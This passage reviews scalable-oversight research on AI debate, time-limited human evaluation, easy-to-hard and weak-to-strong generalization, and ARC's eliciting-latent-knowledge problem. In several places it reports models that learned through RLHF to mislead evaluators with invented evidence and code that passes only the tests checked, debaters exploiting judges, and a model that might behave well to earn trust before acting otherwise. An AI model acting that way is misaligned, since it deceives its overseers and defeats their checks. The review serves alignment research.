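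Khan and colleagues had already run into the same problem when GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, answer general-knowledge questions. They suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments. If so, a better judge might benefit from debate even when no information is hidden from it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with newer models on competitive programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. One model proposes a solution, and a critic, which is free to agree, says whether it thinks the solution is right. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and both models' comments, then decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves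 everything scores badly.

Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although the gain for one of them fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs gained nothing. In the three successful pairs, the critics were better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at it, so the judge had no more accurate opinion to rely on.

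Successful judges also checked what the critic told them, for example by working through a counterexample. In one of the failed pairs, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge checked the solution itself in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only a consultant, but in 31% when it read a debate, where it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

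The critic's first comment provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds changed few verdicts. A single comment takes less work than a full debate, but it is further from the original idea, in which each side exposes the other's lies over many rounds.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic beats the judge on the intended tasks before relying on debate. This measurement requires an answer key, which uncheckable tasks don't have. A developer could still read transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims, but that could only give warning of a failure.

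Other recent results are also mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped human judges but did not consistently help weaker models acting as judges. No text was hidden from either. The paper also describes two 2026 experiments that used debate to train models. In one, training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training produced less reward gaming than a standard method in which an AI model supplies the feedback.

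### Limiting the judge's time

A time limit makes a task harder to check without taking away the judge's material or skill. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used time limits to study whether training on human feedback teaches models to fool people. They asked people to evaluate answers that two language models gave before and after this training. One model answered QuALITY questions and the other solved programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes for each QuALITY question, with the story available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test. For QuALITY, the answer key came from readers with no time limit, and for the programs, it came from a full set of automatic tests.

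Training made people approve the answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely improved the answers. To see whether errors had become harder to spot, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In one of the QuALITY experiments, evaluators accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, the acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly, and it wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests evaluators had time to write.

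The hurried evaluators did not supply the training feedback. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained the model with feedback from a system that imitated human ratings, either ratings of QuALITY answers made without a time limit or general ratings of chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests. The experiment therefore tested whether learning to satisfy an imperfect stand-in for human judgment also made a model better at fooling people, and it did. When they trained models on the true answers instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people much less often.

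The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem the time limit caused, because every evaluator on a task had the same amount of time. Parrish and colleagues varied the limit from 60 to 120 seconds in a pilot, and accuracy hardly changed. But even two minutes is far too little time to read a 5,000-word story. It would be more informative to give some evaluators an hour and check whether the trained model's errors were still harder to catch.

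Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at recognizing bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead people without researchers intending it. Testing on one stand-in, deliberate sabotage, therefore overstated how well the detector would work in a more natural case, even though both cases had answer keys.

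### Which real tasks a hidden text resembles

In a QuALITY debate, the text hidden from the judge is short, and the judge would understand it. It also settles the question, because experimenters discard any question that careful readers disagree about.

Some real oversight problems are similar but larger. Suppose an AI agent has worked for a week and left a log of several million lines, and its supervisor wants to know if it ever deleted a file without permission. The supervisor would understand the relevant line but doesn't have time to find it. One model can quote the line if it exists, and software can confirm that the quotation is real. If a motivated opponent can't find such a line, that is evidence that none exists. The same method can work for questions about a large codebase if the judge is a programmer.

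The size of the hidden text matters, though. Debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment quoted 3.5% of a short story. The same share of a million-line program would be 35,000 lines, so debaters would have to be far more selective, and each side would have many more misleading passages to choose from. Some faults also arise from interactions between distant parts of a program, which no single quotation shows. Even with short stories, Khan and colleagues found that 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

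A new scientific theory is much less like a hidden story. The judge could read every page of the argument and still not know whether the theory is true, because the difficulty lies in the reasoning or in facts that nobody has discovered. Verified quotations would be little help, since those from the physics textbooks of 1880 would have supported the luminiferous aether. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, and suggest that debates in physics might use experimental data instead of quotations. That would work for a theory that someone has tested, but not for choosing between research plans that nobody has tried.

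The main argument for hiding texts is that it gives experimenters control. Khan and colleagues point out that when the judge sees everything the debaters see, it can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge. A hidden story forces it to use the debate. The stories are fictional, so judges rarely start with an opinion. Experimenters know exactly what the judge is missing and can measure how well it does with and without the text. They can also use the strongest available model as the judge, whereas a test based on a skill gap requires a judge weak enough to need help but strong enough to use it. If debate fails on a QuALITY question, experimenters can usually trace the failure to a passage that nobody quoted.

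These are good reasons to use hidden texts for developing a method and finding its faults. But the results don't measure how well the method works when the judge lacks skill, and hiding more text doesn't fix that. Michael and colleagues describe the gap they created as a limited kind of expertise gap. The comparison by Kenton and colleagues suggests that this limitation matters, since debate's advantage over answering alone shrank or vanished for most judges once they could see everything. Success with a hidden text is therefore decent evidence that debate could help a programmer search a long log, but weak evidence that it could help anyone judge a proof they can't follow.

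## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

In a debate, someone still has to judge the hard question. Another approach is to train a model only on easy questions, which people can judge reliably, and hope that it then answers hard ones correctly too. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. If it worked, nobody would need to supervise the hard questions.

To test it, experimenters sort questions with known answers by difficulty, train a model on the easy ones and score it on the hard ones. The score means little without a comparison. A model that gets 58% of the hard questions right after easy training might have got 57% with no training, or 90% after training on other hard questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, therefore combine three results into one number:

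supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

Each term is an accuracy on the same hard test questions. "Easy" is the accuracy of a model trained on easy questions, "hard" is that of the same model trained on hard ones, and "unsupervised" is its accuracy with no examples or training. If these are 58%, 60% and 50%, the supervision gap recovered is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50), or 80%. It is 0% if easy training adds nothing and 100% if easy training works as well as hard training. It can also be negative or higher than 100%.

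The performance gap recovered, the score for experiments with weak supervisors, uses the weak supervisor's accuracy as its baseline. Hase and colleagues instead use the strong model's unaided accuracy, because it is often already higher than a trained weak model's, and that advantage shouldn't be credited to the supervision.

A high score doesn't mean the model is good. If the three accuracies were 21%, 25% and 5%, the model would also recover 80% of the gap, but it would get 79% of the hard questions wrong. The score is also unstable when the gap is small. In the first example, if accuracy after easy training were two points lower, the score would fall from 80% to 60%.

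### Ten easy examples

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions and seven measures of hardness. Six concern people or the text: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required (from remembering to evaluating), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how hard it was for smaller models to learn the right answer. The main experiments used Llama-2-70b, a 2023 model from Meta, which was "trained" only by including eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The table gives one measure for each dataset, with 95% confidence intervals.

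| Dataset | Easy questions | Hard questions | Supervision gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k (math word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Across the six human measures, the model recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. Hase and colleagues concluded that supervising models on hard tasks may be easier than people had thought. The results were similar for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and for most of the other training methods, which used 160 questions instead of ten.

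The estimates are less certain than the headline range suggests. The interval for StrategyQA includes zero, so that experiment alone can't rule out that easy examples had no effect. The intervals are wide because the three lower rows each had only a few hundred hard questions and the gap itself was small. On MMLU as a whole, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%. Scoring on all the questions narrows the intervals but also counts the easy ones.

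Ten high school questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples instead prompt the model to use what it had already learned, regardless of how hard the question is. Their experiment therefore tests elicitation, as a sandwiching experiment does. It can't show that easy training would help on questions whose answers the model has no way to work out. They also couldn't rule out that the models had memorized some of the test answers.

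The model recovered less of the gap when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, it recovered 97% with high school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The eighth-grade and third-grade questions came from ARC rather than MMLU, so the change of dataset may explain part of the drop.

### Hard to answer, hard to label, hard for a model

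Researchers have not agreed on a definition of difficulty, as *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) notes, and an easy-to-hard split can use any of at least three.

A question is hard to answer if most people would get it wrong or need a long time. School grade and the number of reasoning steps are measures of this. A question is hard to label if people can't reliably tell whether a given answer is right. Lengthy calculations are often hard to answer but easy to label, because a computer can check them. So are many famous open problems in mathematics, because a computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language. A question is hard for a model if the model tends to get it wrong. Language models have failed at tasks that people find trivial, such as counting.

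Supervision fails when questions are hard to label, but most experiments split questions by how hard they are to answer, because schools and exam boards record that. Questions that are hard to answer are often hard to label too. Hase and colleagues cite an estimate that people who have or are pursuing PhDs get up to 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong, even though the questions have objective answers. But the "hard" questions in a typical dataset are ones that people found hard and eventually settled.

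Like any stand-in experiment, this one needs known answers for scoring, and it also needs them to train the model that supplies the "hard" term in the formula. Hase and colleagues list the need for reliable labels as a limitation, and warn that their results may not carry over to questions, such as unsolved scientific ones, for which almost no amount of human effort could produce accurate labels.

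"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" includes an experiment that simulated labeling errors by mislabeling some of the training questions, with an error rate twice as high for hard questions as for easy ones. On MMLU, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones once the error rates reached about 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones. Easy training also gave better results more often than not when a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one. Both results make a practical case for collecting easy data, but they concern hard questions that people can label correctly most of the time, and the test answers were still reliable.

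### A scale built from models' mistakes

If the hard questions in an experiment aren't hard for the model, the experiment may overstate how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. To look into this, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the models' own results rather than human opinion. They used item response theory, which testing organizations use to estimate, from one set of answers, how hard the exam questions are and how able the students are, and treated the language models as the students.

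The version they used, the Rasch model, gives every question a difficulty β and every model an ability θ, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% if the two are equal, 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit below. Researchers start from a table of which models got which questions right and look for the abilities and difficulties that best explain it. When every model has attempted every question, this ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got them right, but it also estimates how much harder one question is than another.

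Kordi and colleagues took these tables from a public leaderboard that had tested between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six datasets, including ARC and GSM8k. They sorted each dataset by difficulty into ten equal bins. As a check, they tested newer models not used in the calculation, and these also did worse on each harder bin.

The human measures were poor guides to what is hard for models. Kordi and colleagues compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation for answer length was −0.28, so questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in GSM8k but −0.08 in MATH.

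They then fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time and tested each on the other nine. Models improved most on bins close in difficulty to the one they had trained on, and less on bins further away. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighboring bins and much worse on the harder half. When the gap was wide enough, models sometimes did worse than they had before fine-tuning. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

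This seems to contradict Hase and colleagues. Kordi and colleagues say earlier work may have overestimated the effect. With human measures of difficulty, the "hard" group can contain many questions that models find easy, so a model appears to make a bigger jump than it does. Using ten difficulty bins also reveals long jumps that a split into easy and hard would average with shorter ones.

But the experiments differ in other ways. Kordi and colleagues measured the gain over no training, while Hase and colleagues measured how close easy training came to hard training. If hard training adds only one point, easy training can match it and still be almost useless. This may have happened on ARC, where Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from any bin. Their models had also already learned to follow instructions, so a few examples had less ability to bring out than in a model that only continues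 text. Some of their bins were also tiny, with about 76 questions each in the smallest dataset, which had 756 in total.

Model-based difficulty ratings also have a flaw: a wrong answer key makes capable models appear to fail a question, so it is rated among the hardest. The hardest bin therefore probably has a disproportionate share of mislabeled and ambiguous questions, and scoring errors may explain some of the poor transfer to it.

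### What later experiments add

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that the training method matters as much as the difficulty of the questions. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) generated arithmetic and logic problems with a program, so that no model could have seen the answers before, and set the difficulty by the number of reasoning steps, quantities or characters. They trained models on the lower levels and tested them on higher ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, usually improved accuracy on the harder levels. Fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes left accuracy lower than before training. Mordig and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned models imitate the structure of the solutions, while reinforcement learning encourages models to search for an answer. Kordi and colleagues used only fine-tuning,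 so their results may understate how well models trained with other methods do on hard questions.

In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on generated problems with a fixed number of operations and tested them on problems with 2 to 20. Training on easy problems improved results on easy problems but worsened them on harder ones. Training on very hard problems with too little data worsened results everywhere. The best difficulty lay in between, and it rose with more data or a stronger starting model. How easy a question is therefore depends on the model, which makes it harder for developers to apply a result to a more capable one.

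Other results favor easy data. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model trained with reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3 of MATH solved 29.0% of level 4 problems, compared with 12.5% for one trained on all five levels. The level 4 and 5 problems were apparently too hard for the model to learn from. But *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which trained models to copy a stronger teacher, found that they generally did better with a broad mix of difficulties than with only very easy or only very hard problems.

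Questions can also differ in ways other than difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares two kinds of transfer. Most training methods helped when the test problems were more complex than the training problems but had the same form. When the test problems called for the same procedure but presented it in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative. Tasks that people can't check will probably differ from the training tasks in both complexity and form.

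### Training graders instead of answerers

Developers can also use the easy questions to train a grader, called a reward model, that judges solutions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, expected judging to carry over to hard questions better than answering does, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. If the grader can check individual steps, that may help, since many steps in a hard solution are no harder than those in an easy one.

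Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and hid the solutions to the hard problems. Models that learned to write solutions from the easy levels alone scored up to 3.2 points lower on a test of all levels than models trained on everything (32.2% compared with 35.4%). They then used reward models trained on the easy levels to weigh many attempts at each problem. This worked better than taking the most common answer, and the advantage was larger on harder problems.

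They also used a reward model for reinforcement learning. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model trained on all levels. But most of the improvement came from easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. Accuracy on the 262 hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or from 39 correct answers to 42. With different training data, the number of correct answers on hard problems rose from 32 to 39.

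The results on programming were better. Sun and colleagues trained a grader on introductory problems and had it choose the best of 16 programs for each test problem. With the larger model, this raised the share of interview-level problems fully solved from 3.3% for a single attempt to 10.7%, and the share of competition-level problems from 0% to 3%.

Graders do seem to carry over better than answerers here, although the gains are small where they matter most.

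### From level 1 to level 2 to level 3

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains how testing a model on harder questions than it was trained on could support conclusions about tasks no human can check. Suppose physicists can check problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it would also do well on level 3.

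Data from Mordig and colleagues allow a rough test of this idea. They used reinforcement learning to train models on arithmetic problems with 1 to 5 steps, then tested them on problems with up to 18. If people could check only problems with up to 6 steps, they could measure how accuracy changes from 5 steps to 6 and extend the line to predict accuracy on problems with 11 to 18 steps. If they could check up to 8 steps, they could extend the line from 6 to 8. The table compares these predictions with the real results, assuming the longer problems were spread evenly across step counts.

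| Model | Accuracy at 5, 6 and 8 steps | Predicted for 11–18 steps from 5 and 6 | Predicted for 11–18 steps from 6 and 8 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90%, 87%, 71% | 62% | 20% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98%, 98%, 95% | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80%, 81%, 60% | 90% | 7% | 28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98%, 95%, 93% | 70% | 87% | 75% |

Predicting from a single step worked badly, giving 90% for a model that scored 28%. Two of the four predictions from 6 and 8 steps were quite close, but the others were off by 12 and 21 points. The argument is therefore stronger if researchers check several levels beyond the training data and look at the trend. These problems are also a very favorable case, because every extra step is more of the same kind of arithmetic.

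In physics, nobody knows how far apart the difficulty levels are. The Rasch scale would give a distance, but researchers can't place a question on it without knowing which models got it right, and for level 3 they don't know that. They could still count the words or reasoning steps in a level 3 problem, but Kordi and colleagues found that such measures are only loosely related to how hard problems are for models.

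The step from level 2 to level 3 also crosses the limit of what people can check, unlike the step from level 1 to level 2. A model that gives correct answers and one that gives answers people approve of would match on tasks people can check, so adding more levels below the limit wouldn't tell them apart. Researchers would do better to use questions that people get wrong in predictable ways but that another method can settle, and see whether the model gives the correct answer or the mistake people usually make.

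For some questions, experts can check one answer more easily than another. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives the example of asking an AI whether a research paper is missing a key idea. If the AI names one, an expert can usually check it, but if the AI replies that the paper looks good, the expert can't easily confirm that nothing is missing. A test set built from answers that experts could confirm would therefore contain many replies that name a missing idea and few that say the paper looks good.

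Carlsmith adds that the argument fails for a model that deliberately misleads its developers, because such a model could do well at level 2 to be trusted with level 3. For other models, he thinks studying behavior in this way can be very informative. Bowkis and colleagues are more cautious. They think developers would need either a theory that predicts how training carries over or a way to evaluate the real task before relying on the argument. They suggest building such a theory by comparing different training tasks on recently solved research problems, using older models so that there are more problems to choose from.

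## Using a non-expert or a weaker model in place of the human supervisor

In easy-to-hard experiments, the model learns only from labels that people can trust. On harder tasks, people may keep supervising but get some labels wrong. Experiments with a weaker supervisor, either a non-expert or a smaller model, imitate this situation.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version of their sandwiching protocol on two multiple-choice datasets. These were MMLU, which consists largely of practice exam questions from high school to professional level, and QuALITY, with a limit of five minutes per question. They hired ten people, five for each task, and let them chat with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model. Participants could ask anything and restart the conversation at any time, but they couldn't train the model. The researchers used an answer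 key in place of the experts.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Accepting every answer from the model would only have matched its score. Participants scored about ten points higher than the model at its best, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. On the exam questions, they learned to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the answers were consistent. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked for it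 in the text.

The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes accepted the model's false claims because they sounded plausible and the participants knew too little to check them.

Two choices make the result harder to interpret. First, the experimenters showed participants the right answer after each question. Participants probably learned little about the subjects this way, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves, but they could see which strategies worked. Second, the experimenters excluded one person from each task for outscoring the model while working alone, with 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories. These exclusions fit the design, which needs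 supervisors who know less than the model, but they also remove the people the model was least likely to help and leave only four participants per task.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Experiments with people are slow, and they need a task on which the available people happen to be weaker than the model. In 2023, Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, avoided both problems by using a small model as the supervisor. Their method has four steps:

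1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a much larger model on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. This score is the ceiling.

If the larger model outperforms its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call the result weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

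PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

They illustrate PGR with an image experiment in which the weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right on 56.6% of pictures. A stronger model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%. A second, smaller model reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, for a PGR of about 58%. The smaller model closed more of its gap but was still less accurate, so a high PGR, like a high supervision gap recovered, doesn't mean a model is usually right.

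The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger strong model | What improved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (yes-or-no questions) | Over 20% even for very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest models | PGR rose | A term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own answers |
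| Chess puzzles (best first move) | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the gap was small | PGR fell | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
| Reward modelling (which chat reply people prefer) | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little or no improvement | Extra training on the text of the chats, without the ratings |

The confidence term, which let the strong model disagree with a label when it was sure of a different answer, made the biggest difference. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked on all three tasks, and results were weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train assistants. Methods that AI agents have since found at Anthropic do much better on chat preferences.

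EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen1.5, supervising an 8-billion-parameter one, Llama 3. The larger model consistently outperformed its supervisor across 21 language datasets. Most of the changes EleutherAI tried did not help, although there were possible signs that the confidence term did.

A model can learn to outperform its supervisor. Burns and colleagues explain that the weak labels don't need to teach the strong model anything new, because it already has the ability and only has to learn which task to apply it to. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a related explanation, that the supervisor and the strong model each have knowledge the other lacks. A model that starts at 60% accuracy can therefore reach 75% after learning from a supervisor that is right 70% of the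 time.

### Does a weak model make the same mistakes as a person?

How well the strong model does depends on which mistakes its supervisor makes as well as how many. Burns and colleagues tested this by flipping some correct labels, always as many as a weak model would get wrong. They flipped labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, or on those where the strong model was most sure of the right answer. The strong model's accuracy varied widely depending on which labels were flipped.

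The random errors were among the least harmful. A model can't learn a rule for predicting them, so with enough data it mostly ignores them. In another test, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor only part of the information that the strong model used, so the strong model could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. The strong model then did little better than the supervisor.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a version of this result for linear learners. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but a model ends up with an error of 3 after learning from one set and 6 after learning from the other. The results differ because the learner inherits the supervisors' largest errors if they follow a pattern it can represent, and otherwise filters them out. Li and Cai also show that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal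 whether a given supervisor will help. A few correct labels can, but nobody can supply them for uncheckable tasks. The proofs apply only loosely to a fine-tuned language model, which is a more complex learner.

A small model is therefore a good substitute for a person only if its mistakes affect the strong model in the same way, which there is reason to doubt. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models. Models are also poor at imitating human mistakes when asked to. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), models played real students in a tutoring chat, and most of their errors were not the ones the students had made. In *ChatBench* (2025), a model that imitated people using a chatbot greatly overestimated how often they got the right answer.

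Some human mistakes are slips that another person wouldn't make, and a vote can remove many of them. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, a vote among four people working without the model raised accuracy on the exam questions from 57% to 66%. Voting doesn't remove misconceptions that most people share, like the physicists' belief in the aether. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes research on weak-to-strong training in which strong models inherit their supervisors' systematic mistakes, and in which confident wrong labels do much more damage under a distribution shift. Slips would therefore probably do little harm to a strong model, while shared misconceptions would probably do a great deal.

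### Copying the supervisor

A strong model that learned to predict its supervisor perfectly would be no better than the supervisor, and its PGR would be zero. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. On chat preferences, when the gap between the two models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely.

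Larger strong models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve, but Burns and colleagues think their results may be too optimistic. Their strong models had learned to predict text written mostly by people, not the answers of a small language model. A future model trained on human text may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes, so it could copy a human supervisor much more easily than these models copied a small model.

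"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme case of the strong model copying its weak supervisor. Each question included a sentence giving the supervisor's opinion, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the model could read the label instead of having to predict it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. Results with human supervisors would probably fall between these and the main ones, but the experiment doesn't show where.

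*ChatBench* gives some idea of how quickly a model can learn to predict human mistakes. Fine-tuning a model to imitate people, using their conversations about 237 questions, raised the correlation between its predictions and people's real accuracy by 22 to 26 points. Imitation was the goal in that experiment, but anyone who trains a model on human labels gives it much the same kind of data, whether or not they want it to learn people's mistakes.

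### Reporting what is true or what people believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, describes more precisely his fear that a model might learn to tell people what they want to hear. ARC imagines an AI system that predicts what will happen in a room where a diamond sits on a pedestal in front of a camera. People want to train it to answer questions about the room. It could learn to report what it knows, which ARC calls direct translation, or to work out what a person watching the video would believe and report that, which ARC calls the human simulator.

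Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen that shows the camera an untouched room. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. The two give the same answers to questions that people can judge, so training could produce either one.

ARC offered prizes for ways to get the direct translator and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main groups of proposals and gives a counterexample to each. One proposal uses the fact that the human simulator's answers can change abruptly. Suppose the thief puts up the screen a little faster on each attempt. The human simulator reports the theft until the screen goes up between two frames of the video, and then it reports that the diamond is safe. The direct translator reports the theft every time. Training might therefore penalize answers that change a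 lot when the world changes only a little. ARC's counterexample is that the system may not represent the world in a way that changes smoothly. If it stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, a tiny change such as adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

ARC rejects a method if it can describe a plausible case in which the method fails. This is a demanding standard, and the contest doesn't show that real models become human simulators. Burns and colleagues did find evidence of a milder gap between what a model has learned and what it answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on correct labels. The probe was right 72% of the time on strong models that had seen no weak labels and 78% on strong models trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for models trained fully on correct labels. The 78% was clearly higher than the accuracy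 of those weak-label-trained models' own answers. Their internal activity therefore contained information that their answers left out, but the researchers needed correct labels to read it.

Weak-to-strong experiments can't show much about the human simulator, because their strong models had no special skill at simulating their supervisors. An experiment with human supervisors could show more about it.

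### People and models as judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues compared non-experts and weaker models as supervisors. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and wrote a true statement and a plausible false one for each of 100 subtopics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements, or for only one in the consultancy version. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the arguments. They collected 507 human judgments across five setups, including group discussions and a setup where judges read a debate and then answered a question on a related subtopic.

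In the main debate setup, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The number of people who changed their minds is more informative:

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were about three times as likely to switch as people who had been right. After hearing a single advocate, people switched about equally often in both directions, so the advocate persuaded them without informing them. Hearing the advocate also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, a bigger increase than in the debate group.

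For models acting as judges, without any special instructions, the results depended on the model:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. An experimenter who used GPT-5.2 in place of people would conclude that debate helps, and one who used Gemma would conclude that it does harm. Neither would learn much about people, because even the weakest model in the table started out more accurate than the people were after the debate. The models were weaker than the debater, but they probably knew relevant facts from training that the people did not.

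Carro and colleagues tried to fix this by instructing models to hold a false belief about the general topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft has ever flown reliably. This made the models about as inaccurate as people who really held such a belief, but they responded differently to the debate. Accuracy among the misinformed people rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, although with only 45 of them the rise was not significant on its own. Among the models instructed to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they asked the model both to stay in character and to revise its view if the reasons were strong enough, and some models may have given more weight to staying in character.

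These results are evidence against replacing people with models when the judge has a mistaken belief that needs correcting. The replacement is easier to justify when the judge only lacks access to a text, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which debate helped both people and models.

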